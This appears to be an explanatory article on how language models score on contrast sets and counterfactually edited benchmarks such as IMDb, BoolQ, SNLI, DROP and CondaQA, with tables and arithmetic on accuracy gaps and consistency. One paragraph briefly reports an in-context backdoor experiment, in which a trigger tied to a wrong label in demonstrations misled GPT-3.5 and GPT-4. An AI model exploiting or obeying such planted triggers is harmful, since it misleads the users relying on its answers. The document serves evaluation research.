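# How large language models perform on contrast sets and counterfactual revisions, 2023 to 2026

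## What is a contrast set, and what did the first ones show?

A contrast set is a small group of test items for a language model. It consists of one item from an existing benchmark and one or more edited copies, which differ from the original by a few words and mostly have a different right answer. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use contrast sets to check whether a model scores well on a benchmark because it has the skill the benchmark is meant to test, or because it relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the benchmark's right answers but doesn't require the skill.

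Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed the method under this name and wrote edited items for ten benchmarks. One of the original items is a short film review. The reviewer had high hopes despite a bad newspaper review, was "extremely tolerant", sat through the whole film and "felt quite sick by the end", so the correct label is negative. The edited version replaces "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy", which makes the correct label positive. The rest is unchanged, including the high hopes and the bad newspaper review. A program that had learnt to label every review containing the word "bad" as negative would get the original right and the edited version wrong, so only the edited version would reveal the flaw.

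### How a high score can hide a shortcut

Benchmark makers usually collect one pool of examples and split it at random into training and test sets, so the habits of the people who wrote the examples appear in both. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such habits can help a model. It examined SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses to order, and they took shortcuts. To contradict a photo caption, they often wrote that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping, or they mentioned a cat (probably because so many of the photos showed dogs). A simple word-based classifier that was given only the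 hypothesis, and so could not be doing inference, labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

Models that received both sentences seem to have relied on the same words. The best of three such models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the others.

Film reviews contain such patterns too. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found that simple classifiers trained on IMDb reviews associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. These words do predict the label in that pool, but they don't show what a given reviewer thought of a given film. A larger test set from the same pool would not help because it would contain the same patterns, so Gardner and colleagues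 edit existing test items.

### Two kinds of edit, two kinds of editor

The definition of a contrast set starts with an original item *x* and some measure of distance *d* between texts. All the texts *x′* with *d*(*x*, *x′*) below a small threshold, each with its correct label, make up the local decision boundary around *x*. A contrast set is a sample of these texts, normally ones whose labels differ from that of *x*. Nobody has a satisfactory *d* for text, so Gardner and his co-authors left both the distance and the sampling to expert judgement. The editors were NLP researchers who knew the benchmark well, in most cases its original authors. They usually needed one to three minutes per edited item, but about fifteen for sentence parsing.

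They also made the edits without a model at hand, to avoid fitting them to one model's quirks. Bowman (2021) explains in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if people collect only items that a given model gets wrong, that model scores zero by construction, and similar models will score badly whatever their ability.

The edits in the film review are answer-changing edits, which make the original answer wrong. An answer-preserving edit, such as a typing error in "entire" or a magazine in place of the newspaper, leaves it right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) introduced *CheckList*, a set of behavioural tests for NLP models that covers both kinds. Its invariance tests apply a harmless change and require the same prediction, while its directional expectation tests require the prediction to change in a stated way. Answer-preserving edits expose a model that reacts to irrelevant detail. A model that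 ignores relevant detail passes them, so an answer-changing edit is needed to detect that fault. Contrast sets consist mainly of answer-changing edits, which are also harder to automate. A program can paraphrase a sentence, but to reliably change a sentence's correct label, it would in most cases already have to be able to do the task.

Gardner's team edited reviews from an earlier project by Kaushik and colleagues, who had hired crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do the same job. Each worker received a review and a target label, and had to revise the text to fit the new label while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The edited review is called a counterfactual revision. One worker changed a scene from "worst" to "wildest" and a rating from three stars out of ten to eight; others added sarcastic quotation marks. Each revision cost 65 cents, and the whole collection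 cost a little under $10,800. Unlike Gardner's team, Kaushik's team wanted training data that would reduce models' reliance on shortcuts, as well as a test for those shortcuts.

Weak models did poorly on the revised reviews. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers trained further on each task, scored 93.2% on original reviews and 88.3% on revised ones after training on 19,000 reviews. The same BERT setup scored 84.2% on experts' edits of the same reviews. The experts' edits were therefore harder, but the difference is about 20 reviews out of 488, which is too small to support a strong conclusion.

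SNLI shows the mechanism more clearly because workers revised one sentence and left the other alone. In one pair, the premise has a man standing on a river bank and the hypothesis is that he is fishing, so the label is neutral. A worker revised the premise so that the man had only a camera, and the unchanged hypothesis became a contradiction. BERT, trained on the full half-million SNLI pairs, scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. A classifier that received only hypotheses scored 69.0% on original pairs and 15.4% on pairs with a revised premise, far below chance. Each original has two revised premises, one for each of the other two labels, and this classifier gives the same answer for both as it gave for the original. That answer is wrong on both revisions if it was right on the original, and right on one of them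 if it was wrong. The classifier's expected accuracy on the revisions is therefore half of the 31% it originally got wrong, or 15.5%.

Training on revised examples can close such a gap. When Kaushik's team added the revised reviews to the 19,000 originals, BERT scored 93.2% on originals and 93.9% on revisions. But BERT could also learn to tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The editors had therefore introduced detectable patterns, and some of the improvement may come from learning them. For a similar reason, Gardner and colleagues keep their contrast sets out of training.

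### Accuracy gap and consistency

Two numbers summarise a model's performance on contrast sets. With one edited item per original, the accuracy gap is the model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the edited items, in percentage points. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every item correctly, including the original.

The two accuracies do not fix the consistency, but they confine it. A set counts only if both its items are right, so consistency cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*. In the other direction, each wrong answer spoils at most one set, so the wrong answers together spoil at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of them. Hence

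max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ consistency ≤ min(*a*, *b*).

Suppose a model scores 90% on each half of 100 pairs, so it gets ten originals and ten edited items wrong. Consistency is 80% if those errors fall in twenty different pairs, 90% if they fall in the same ten pairs, and an expected 81% (0.9 × 0.9) if errors on the two halves are independent. The accuracy gap is zero in all three cases. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, derive similar limits from the pooled number of right answers. Here that number is 180 out of 200, which again allows 80 to 90 consistent pairs. They use these limits to build a measure called relative consistency, which compares a model's consistency with that of equally accurate models.

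Where a model's consistency falls within these limits shows what kind of errors it makes. In a two-label task like the film reviews, a model that always gives an original and its edited copy the same label gets exactly one of each pair right, so its pooled accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero. More generally, consistency is at its lower limit when no pair has both items wrong. In a two-label task, this means that the model gave both items the same label in every pair it failed.

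### The scores of 2020

Each model in the table below was at or near the best of its time and was trained on the benchmark's own training set. RoBERTa, which appears four times, is a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT.

| Benchmark and task | Model | Original items | Edited items | Gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
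| PERSPECTRUM, stance for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions on a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| DROP, numerical reasoning over a passage | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2, statements about two photographs | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| MATRES, order of events | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| Quoref, who or what a passage refers to | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
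| UD English, attachment of phrases in a sentence | Biaffine + ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| ROPES, applying a described cause to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

Scores can't be compared across rows because the scoring rules differ. DROP and Quoref, for instance, give partial credit for overlapping words. But the scores change in the same direction in every row.

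For IMDb, the lower limit on consistency is 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0. The reported 77.8 is slightly lower, which would be impossible if all three figures came from the same reviews; the score on originals probably comes from a different sample. Even as an approximation, 77.8 puts BERT's consistency near the lowest value possible given its two accuracy scores. BERT gave the original and the edited review the same label in roughly a fifth of the pairs, and hardly ever got both wrong. A model relying on a shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would one that takes in "amused" and "happy" and gives them too little weight against a bad notice and a film someone had to sit through.

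DROP has the largest gap. Its questions require counting, sorting and arithmetic on a passage. Gardner and colleagues knew that the most common answer to a "how many" question is 2, and that questions about the order of events tend to follow the order of the paragraph. Their edits swapped "shortest" for "longest", reordered events, or added a step of reasoning. An added step makes a question harder, but that can explain only part of the drop, because MTMSN (a question-answering system on top of BERT) did best on those questions in a sample of 100 edited items. It scored 67.5 on them, against 53.2 where the edit inverted the meaning of the question and 47.3 where it reordered events. The consistency of 39.0 also needs careful interpretation. Many DROP sets hold more than one edited item, which gives a model more chances to fail, so the two-item limits do not apply. A set also counts as consistent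 only if every answer in it scores above 0.8 on a scale to 1.

To check whether the edited items were harder for everybody, the researchers tested themselves on four of the ten benchmarks, with nobody answering items they had edited. On IMDb they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. Their scores fell by 1.2 points on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. These drops are all much smaller than the models', but DROP was not among the four benchmarks.

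These low scores proved more than high scores would have. The editors can write only a few of the possible edits to each item, so a contrast set can show that a model makes errors on similar inputs but can't rule them out.

### From training to prompting

In 2020 a suspected shortcut had an address. A model had learnt its task from one training set, and anyone could count how often "sleeping" occurred there in contradictions. By 2023 the usual way to use a language model was different. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a survey, describes the change: instead of training a model on each benchmark, people write an instruction for a much larger general model, perhaps with a few worked examples, and leave its parameters as they are. Shortcuts did not thereby become impossible. The survey reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model,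 favoured answers that were frequent or came in a certain position in its examples, and answers made of words common in the text it had originally trained on. But no single benchmark's training set could any longer account for what such a model did wrong. (The break was not clean. The makers of some instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow written requests, put the old benchmarks' training sets into that training.)

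Some researchers had reason to expect the accuracy gap to disappear. Bowman warned that papers kept citing the failures of old systems as if they applied to new ones. His main example was a 2017 test that added misleading material to reading passages. The best system that year scored 39, and a 2019 system scored 69. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave GPT-3 the BoolQ contrast set. GPT-3 and RoBERTa were about level on the original questions, at 85.5% and 86.1%, but on the edited ones GPT-3 scored 80.0% and RoBERTa 71.1%. GPT-3's drop in accuracy was nearly two thirds smaller than RoBERTa's, even though the experimenters had not trained it on BoolQ.

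Others expected the gap to return under other edits. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between a feature of the text and the label is spurious, because no single word determines the answer regardless of context. If so, there are practically endless possible shortcuts, and a model can stop using the ones that the editors of 2020 happened to test and still rely on the rest. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, still found significant gaps on contrast sets and concluded that scale alone would not remove them. If the first expectation is right, edits that nobody has written yet should lower a strong model's scores only a little. If the second is right, its scores on the old contrast sets can rise to the level of its scores on the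 originals, while new edits to other material open the gap again.

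## Do chat models still stumble on edited reviews, inference pairs and yes/no questions?

By early 2023, chat models did almost as well on edited film reviews and yes/no questions as on the originals. ChatGPT lost less than one point on each of the two contrast sets, where BERT and RoBERTa had lost 10 to 15 points in 2020. Other large models of the time lost between 2 and 11. There is less evidence on inference pairs, and it is of a different kind. All of these scores are now dated, and they are hard to interpret because it is unclear exactly what the published figures count and whether the models had already seen the edited items in training.

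### How HELM scores a contrast set

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. It gave each model five worked examples in the prompt and measured seven properties, including robustness to small changes in the input.

HELM used edits that preserve the right answer and edits that change it. Programs made the answer-preserving edits, such as misspellings and changes of capitalisation. Answer-changing edits are harder to automate, so HELM used the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues for IMDb and BoolQ, the only two of its benchmarks that had them. It excluded the BoolQ edits that leave the right answer unchanged.

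HELM's robustness score takes each model's worst result within a set. If *x*ᵢ is an original item, *T*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is one version of it, and *m* is 1 when the model gives the right answer for that version and 0 when it doesn't, then

robustness = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ *m*(*T*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ)).

A set scores zero if the model gets any version wrong. The unedited original always counts as one of the versions, so the score can't exceed accuracy on the originals. On contrast sets, HELM's robustness is therefore the same as consistency. Subtracting it from accuracy on the originals gives the share of sets in which the model got the original right and at least one edited item wrong, not the accuracy gap.

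GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, scored 95.6% on the original IMDb reviews and 86.9% for robustness, the share of pairs in which it labelled both reviews correctly. In the remaining 8.7% of pairs where it labelled the original correctly, it got the edited review wrong. Its accuracy on the edited reviews alone must be between 86.9% and 91.3%, depending on how many it labelled correctly after missing the original. The accuracy gap between original and edited reviews is therefore between 4.3 and 8.7 points. BERT in 2020 got the original right and the edited review wrong in 16.0% of pairs, so GLM-130B made this kind of error roughly half as often, with five examples instead of a training set.

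In 2022, strong models that scored about the same on the original reviews still differed on the edited ones. Nine models scored around 95% on the originals, including one with 7.5 billion parameters and one with 530 billion. GLM-130B led narrowly but had one of the largest drops on the contrast set. Misspellings and similar automatic edits lowered its score by only 1.7 points. Liang and colleagues concluded that tests that rely on automatic edits may underestimate how fragile a model is.

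Weak models did far worse. Babbage, a small OpenAI model, scored 52% on original reviews and 8.6% for robustness, so when it labelled an original correctly, it mislabelled the edited copy more than four times out of five. Random guessing would do so only half the time, so babbage must have been giving many reviews the same label before and after the edit. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, scored 55% on original BoolQ questions and 3.6% for robustness. Its robustness score is harder to interpret because a question may have several edited copies. Random guessing would get every version right in 25% of sets with two versions but in only 6% of sets with four, so GPT-J may have been repeating one answer or guessing.

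### ChatGPT on the same two sets

Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023) used HELM's settings to test a December 2022 version of ChatGPT in *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*. They compared it with GLM-130B and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They used a random 80% of each dataset. They gave ChatGPT no worked examples, as in ordinary use, and gave the other two models five.

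The table gives their scores in per cent. The last column is the original score minus the contrast-set score, in points.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Misspelled | Reformatted | Contrast set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | ChatGPT | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| IMDb | InstructGPT | 93.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.2 | 2.0 |
| IMDb | GLM-130B | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 2.3 |
| BoolQ | ChatGPT | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 0.7 |
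| BoolQ | InstructGPT | 89.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
| BoolQ | GLM-130B | 79.5 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 68.5 | 11.0 |

In every row the contrast set causes the largest drop. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT, too, was more susceptible to edits that change the meaning than to misspellings and formatting. But on IMdb the contrast set causes a drop only 0.1 points larger than reformatting does. ChatGPT's drop of 0.3 points is also about the same as the 0.4 that human testers lost on IMDb in 2020, so it is no reason to suspect a shortcut.

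If the team followed HELM's rule, the 95.7% in the contrast-set column is the share of IMDb pairs in which ChatGPT got both the original and the edited review right. If the column is plain accuracy on edited reviews, ChatGPT's accuracies on the original and edited reviews imply that it got both right in 91.7% to 95.7% of pairs. Either way, the share is above 90%, compared with 77.8% for BERT.

The GLM-130B row is a reason for caution. HELM's figures imply that the model's accuracy on IMDb falls by at least 4.3 points, but the table gives a drop of 2.3, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the discrepancy. Different worked examples or a different sample of reviews might. Only a few hundred IMDb reviews have an edited copy, so the drops might also have shrunk because the other reviews counted towards the contrast-set score with their original text. But even if all the IMDb drops were too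 small by the factor that separates the two GLM figures (nearly four), ChatGPT's corrected drop would be only about one point. The commentary on the IMDb results also gives an average loss of about 5% for InstructGPT and GLM-130B, although no single drop in those rows of the table is that large.

BoolQ has a longer series of scores. RoBERTa lost 15.0 points in 2020, and GPT-3 lost 5.5 in the test by Si and colleagues. InstructGPT then lost 2.5 and ChatGPT 0.7. GLM-130B does not fit this pattern of shrinking losses, since it lost 11.0 points despite being not much smaller than GPT-3.

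One difference is that InstructGPT and ChatGPT were trained to follow instructions. HELM's wider results also suggest that this training helps. Across its core benchmarks, the most accurate and most robust model was text-davinci-002, the version of InstructGPT in the table. An instruction-tuned model from Anthropic ranked in the top three on both measures, although it was less than a tenth the size of the largest model compared. But these models also differ in their training data, which their makers have mostly not described, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Gupta and colleagues also still found gaps in Flan-T5, another instruction-tuned model.

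ChatGPT received no worked examples, which further complicates the comparison. Such examples should help a model by showing what form the answer should take, but they can also introduce shortcuts of their own, as they did for GPT-3.

### Inference pairs as worked examples

In *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they included a correctly labelled counterfactual example in the prompt as a demonstration. The material included natural language inference pairs from SNLI that Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers had revised.

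For the pair about the man on the river bank, such a prompt could use the revised premise, in which the man has only a camera, as the demonstration and label "he is fishing" a "contradiction". The model must then label the original pair, which is almost identical but neutral. A model that answers by resemblance would copy the demonstration's label. Wang and colleagues found that counterfactual demonstrations did not mislead GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and generally helped them.

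This result suggests that the model does more than the crudest kind of surface matching. It isn't an accuracy gap, though, so it can't be compared with BERT's 54.3% on revised premises. The task is also easier in one respect, because the model sees both versions and can compare them to find the detail that differs. In an ordinary contrast-set test, it sees one version at a time and has to give that detail its proper weight without the other version for comparison.

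Two further experiments in *DecodingTrust* show that a prompt can introduce a shortcut. When a cue in the demonstrations happened to go with the right label, it was more likely to mislead GPT-3.5 than GPT-4. Both models also gave wrong answers to inputs containing a trigger that the demonstrations had tied to a wrong label (a "backdoor"), and GPT-4 was the more vulnerable. So even if the models no longer relied on the shortcuts that BERT learnt from SNLI, they could still learn a new one from a handful of examples.

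### Had the models seen the edited items?

The edited items from Kaushik's and Gardner's teams had been public for more than two years when OpenAI released the version of ChatGPT that Zhuo's team tested. Liang and colleagues warned in 2022 that models may differ greatly in how much of the test material they have been exposed to, and that little is known about how much this compromises the results.

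Contamination can widen or narrow the accuracy gap. A model that has memorised an original review and its rating may repeat that rating for the edited copy, which widens the gap. Memorising the edited copies and their labels narrows it, because the model will get them right without any skill. Only this second kind of contamination could make ChatGPT's drops misleadingly small.

For memorisation alone to explain ChatGPT's lead over GPT-3 on the edited BoolQ questions (94.2% against 80.0%), ChatGPT would have had to memorise roughly seven in ten of them. This estimate assumes that ChatGPT answered every memorised question correctly and matched GPT-3's 80.0% on the rest. If *p* is the memorised share, then *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.80 = 0.942, which gives *p* = 0.71. Such a large share is possible, because each contrast set circulates as a file, and a training collection that includes part of a file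 may well include all of it.

GLM-130B provides some counterevidence. It dates from 2022, two years after the BoolQ edits became public, and it still lost 11 points on them. Being available on the internet is evidently not enough to close the gap. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT, whose training data may have been quite different.

A model could also benefit from its training data without having seen any test items. If a chat model was trained on the revised reviews that Kaushik's team used to close BERT's gap on IMDb, it might have learnt the editors' habits along with the task. Its good score on the revised test reviews might then not carry over to edits by other people.

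Having new editors revise the same originals under the same instructions would settle much of this. A model that had memorised the old edits should do worse on the new ones, provided the two sets were equally hard for people. At the usual pace of Gardner's editors, editing 500 reviews would take at most 25 hours. Without such a test, it is most reasonable to think that the improvement since BERT is real, because it appears in several models and began before ChatGPT, but that ChatGPT's near-zero drops may make it look better than it is.

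### Do the sets still separate models?

Strong chat models have very little room left to improve on the IMDb set. ChatGPT's score of 95.7% is 4.3 points short of perfect, or about 21 of the set's 488 edited reviews. The people who tested themselves in 2020 got 6.1% wrong, so careful readers probably disagree on some of those 21. With 488 items, the standard error is nearly one point, so this set can't distinguish two models that both score around 96%, even if they really differ. BoolQ leaves slightly more room, with ChatGPT 5.8 points short of a perfect score.

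The result files that Stanford NLP (2024) published for a later release of HELM cover mathematics, medicine, law and translation, among other subjects, but not IMDb or BoolQ. COMPL-AI, a 2024 test suite that turns the requirements of the EU AI Act into benchmarks, includes the contrast sets for both. They can serve there as a minimum requirement, because a low score would still reveal a serious fault, particularly in a small or cheaply trained model. But they are no longer much help in judging which of two good models is more robust.

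More recent work often has language models edit the old benchmarks. In *iFlip* (2026), a model rewrites IMDb reviews, news articles and SNLI pairs until their labels change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a model writes what its prompt calls a "Contrast Set" by making minimal changes to the premise and leaving the hypothesis alone. These instructions are much the same as those Kaushik's crowdworkers received.

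Human-written edits are still useful for testing the results of such training. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) added model-written counterfactuals in several languages to the training data of classifiers, then tested the classifiers on human-written ones. The extra training generally helped on SIB200, a multilingual collection of texts sorted by topic. On XNLI, a multilingual inference benchmark, it consistently lowered accuracy in English, although classifiers trained on counterfactuals in several languages at once did noticeably better in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Kaushik's remedy therefore does not work everywhere when a model writes the edits.

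*NumPert* (2025) applies the same design to fact-checking. It changes a number in a true claim to make the claim false, then compares a model's accuracy on the altered claims with its accuracy on the originals.

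## Do models track a negation or detail changed in a text?

Models handle a changed negation or detail much less reliably than a changed opinion. ChatGPT labelled almost all edited film reviews correctly by early 2023, but two years later strong models still failed about half of the contrast sets on negation. Edits that change the answer cause most of the drop in scores. On the main negation set, a paraphrase lowers these models' scores by two or three points, whereas a change to what the negation covers lowers them by about 16. The models also get many of the original items wrong, which reduces their consistency regardless of the edit.

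### The 2020 sets on newer models

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, on most of the 2020 contrast sets. They left out the sets on photographs and sentence parsing, and added CondaQA, a 2022 set on negation. Each prompt contained an instruction and eight worked examples.

Flan-T5's consistency was far above the 2020 level on ROPES (17.6% in 2020), Quoref (29.9%), MC-TACO (8.0%) and IMDb (77.8%). Of these four, it was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, the model did better than its predecessors on the original questions, but without a matching rise in consistency. There was also no large gain on MATRES, which tests the order of events.

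Flan-T5's instruction tuning included the training sets of every task except CondaQA. The 2020 models had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair. But the comparison can't show how an instruction-tuned model performs on an unfamiliar task, and Flan-T5 may have learnt some of the same shortcuts as the earlier models.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include explanations and the model writes out its reasoning before answering, did not raise Flan-T5's consistency on any set. A variant in which the model reasons through the question several times and the most common answer is used helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES, the two sets about time.

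Two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Tülu-2, were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average. Tülu-2 beat Flan-T5 only on PERSPECTRUM. On BoolQ and ROPES, Tülu-2 came close to Flan-T5's ordinary score but was less consistent. Gupta's team tested no larger models, so its results don't show how GPT-4 would have done.

The team also trained 19 models on one task at a time and looked at those that scored at least 85% on ordinary test items. The best on IMDb's edited reviews scored 95.7%, only 0.3 points below its ordinary score. The best on BoolQ's contrast set scored 79.3%, a drop of 9.9 points, and the best on the SNLI pairs that Kaushik's crowdworkers had revised scored 82.9%, a drop of 9.2 points. So edited film reviews had become easy for specially trained models too, but edited yes/no questions and inference pairs had not.

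*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports later DROP scores for o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3-70B, an open instruction-tuned model. On the original questions, o3-mini scored 84.3, and its consistency was 53.5%. MTMSN, the system Gardner's team tested in 2020, had scored 79.9, with 39.0% consistency. Llama-3.3-70B was below MTMSN on both measures, at 70.9 and 35.5%, although MTMSN had been trained on DROP.

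### How CondaQA edits a negation

For *CONDAQA*, Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had crowdworkers choose Wikipedia passages that contain a negation, such as the word "not", the phrase "in the absence of", or the prefix in "illegal". The workers edited each passage in three ways, wrote questions about what the negation implies, and answered them for the original passage and all three edits. This produced 14,182 question-answer pairs.

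One passage describes a fire at the home of a musician named Parsons. It destroyed nearly all his possessions "with the exception of a guitar" and a Jaguar car. Could Parsons use his guitar after the fire? According to the original passage, he could. The three edits work as follows:

- A *paraphrase edit* expresses the negation differently, for instance by stating that only the guitar and the car survived. The answer is still yes.
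- A *scope edit* keeps the negation but changes what it covers. Here the guitar burns and only the car survives, so the answer becomes no.
- An *affirmative edit* removes the negation, for instance by having the fire destroy the guitar and the car as well. The answer again becomes no.

Scope edits change the answer to 70.6% of questions, and affirmative edits to 77.7%.

Ravichander's team reports what it calls group consistency for all four passages together. It also reports this measure for pairs of the original passage and one edited version, with a separate score for each kind of edit.

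The edits seem to have left few detectable traces. The team trained BERT to tell from a passage alone which kind of edit it had undergone, and BERT was right 34.4% of the time, only a little better than guessing. It had recognised the revised film reviews 77.3% of the time. A model given only the questions answered 52.3% of them correctly, with a consistency of 11.8%.

Scores in the table are in per cent. "All four" is consistency over all four passages, and the last three columns are for pairs. The scores for o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B come from Gill and colleagues, who used the smaller development set and report accuracy on original passages only. The other scores come from Ravichander and colleagues, who report accuracy on original and edited passages together.

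| Model | Accuracy | All four | Paraphrase | Scope | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 47.8 | 1.4 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 54.0 | 16.3 | 55.5 | 29.9 | 27.8 |
| Flan-T5-11B, no examples | 67.5 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B, trained on CondaQA | 73.3 | 42.2 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 |
| o3-mini, no examples | 72.4 | 45.9 | 69.6 | 55.5 | 56.9 |
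| Llama-3.3-70B, no examples | 78.8 | 48.5 | 76.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 |
| People | 91.9 | 81.6 | 93.6 | 86.5 | 88.2 |

The way the team selected questions somewhat inflates the human scores. Five crowdworkers answered every question, and the team mostly kept those on which at least four agreed. It then scored each worker against the most common answer among the other four. At least four of the five workers are therefore right on any question that passed the filter, so human accuracy could hardly fall below 80%. However, Llama-3.3-70B's consistency is 33 points below the human figure, and the filter is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

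Progress has been slow for the field. Without any training on CondaQA, Llama-3.3-70B beat the best specially trained model of 2022 by only about six points in consistency. Both 2025 models are now old, and a current frontier model might do much better.

### What each kind of edit costs

As with HELM's scores, subtracting a model's pair consistency from its accuracy on the originals gives the share of pairs in which it got only the original right. For Llama-3.3-70B, this share is 2.3% for paraphrase edits, 11.5% for affirmative edits and 16.0% for scope edits. For o3-mini, the shares are 2.8%, 15.5% and 16.9%. These are estimates, since the accuracy and consistency figures may not cover exactly the same questions. Llama-3.3-70B's share for scope edits in 2025 is about the same as BERT's share in 2020 on the IMDb pairs, where the edits changed the opinion expressed (16.0%).

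These errors account for less than half of the failures on scope edits. Llama-3.3-70B failed 37.2% of the scope pairs, and in 21.2% of all pairs it got the original wrong. Models therefore have low consistency on CondaQA both because the questions are hard and because the edits mislead them.

A result for UnifiedQA-v2-3B, the trained model in the table, gives a cleaner comparison of answer-changing and answer-preserving edits because all of them are scope edits. When the model had answered a question correctly for the original passage, it was right 91.0% of the time if the edit left the answer unchanged and 63.2% of the time if the edit changed it. The model evidently kept its first answer too readily. A test made only of paraphrases would not reveal this fault. A program that always answers "No" passes half of the paraphrase pairs but only 8.7% of the affirmative pairs.

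Chain-of-thought prompting failed on Flan-T5, but it helped InstructGPT on CondaQA. InstructGPT's consistency over all four passages was 20.3% with a few worked examples and 27.3% when those examples included explanations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the edits that usually change the answer. Pair consistency rose by 8.7 points for scope edits and 10.9 for affirmative edits, but only 0.4 for paraphrases.

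Negation also remained a weak point in a formal reasoning test of more recent models. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 350 families of reformulated logic problems. Its consistency was 86.6% overall but only 50% on nested negation, where one negation falls inside another. Chain-of-thought prompting did not change the overall figure. Turning on the model's built-in reasoning improved its results on nested negation but severely worsened them on problems with quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", which cancelled the gain.

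### Does training on negation help?

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, gave BERT and RoBERTa extra training on pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences. In one exercise, the model read a sentence and predicted whether the next one contained a negation. In the other, it judged whether a second sentence was the true continuation or a copy in which a program had added or removed a "not". After both exercises and the usual training on CondaQA, the larger version of RoBERTa had a consistency of 34.8%, compared with 29.6% without the exercises.

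Their figures also show that a small accuracy gap can hide inconsistent answers. Without the extra exercises, RoBERTa scored 66.6% on the original passages and 65.6% on the affirmative edits, a gap of one point, but it answered both versions correctly in only 45.8% of pairs. It got only the original right in about a fifth of the pairs and only the edited version right in another fifth, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the gap. The gap was larger for scope edits, at 5.9 points.

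Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, used the first of these exercises with over 200 different negations. RoBERTa's consistency on CondaQA rose from 12.7% to 33.4% when the exercise concentrated on negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "unable" and "careless". This gain is much larger than the one Rezaei and Blanco reported, but most of it may come from a weak baseline, because RoBERTa started 17 points lower than in their study and finished slightly lower too. The exercise did little for Llama-3.2-3B, a small chat model, whose consistency rose from 14.8% to 15.3%.

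Tan and Blanco also tested their models on ScoNe-NLI, a 2023 set of inference pairs based on SNLI that tests whether a model can work out what a negation covers. The extra exercises raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 53.4% to 64.4%, close to the 64.0% scored by text-davinci-003, an older and much larger OpenAI model. RoBERTa, already trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, scored 64.4% without the exercises and at best 64.6% with them.

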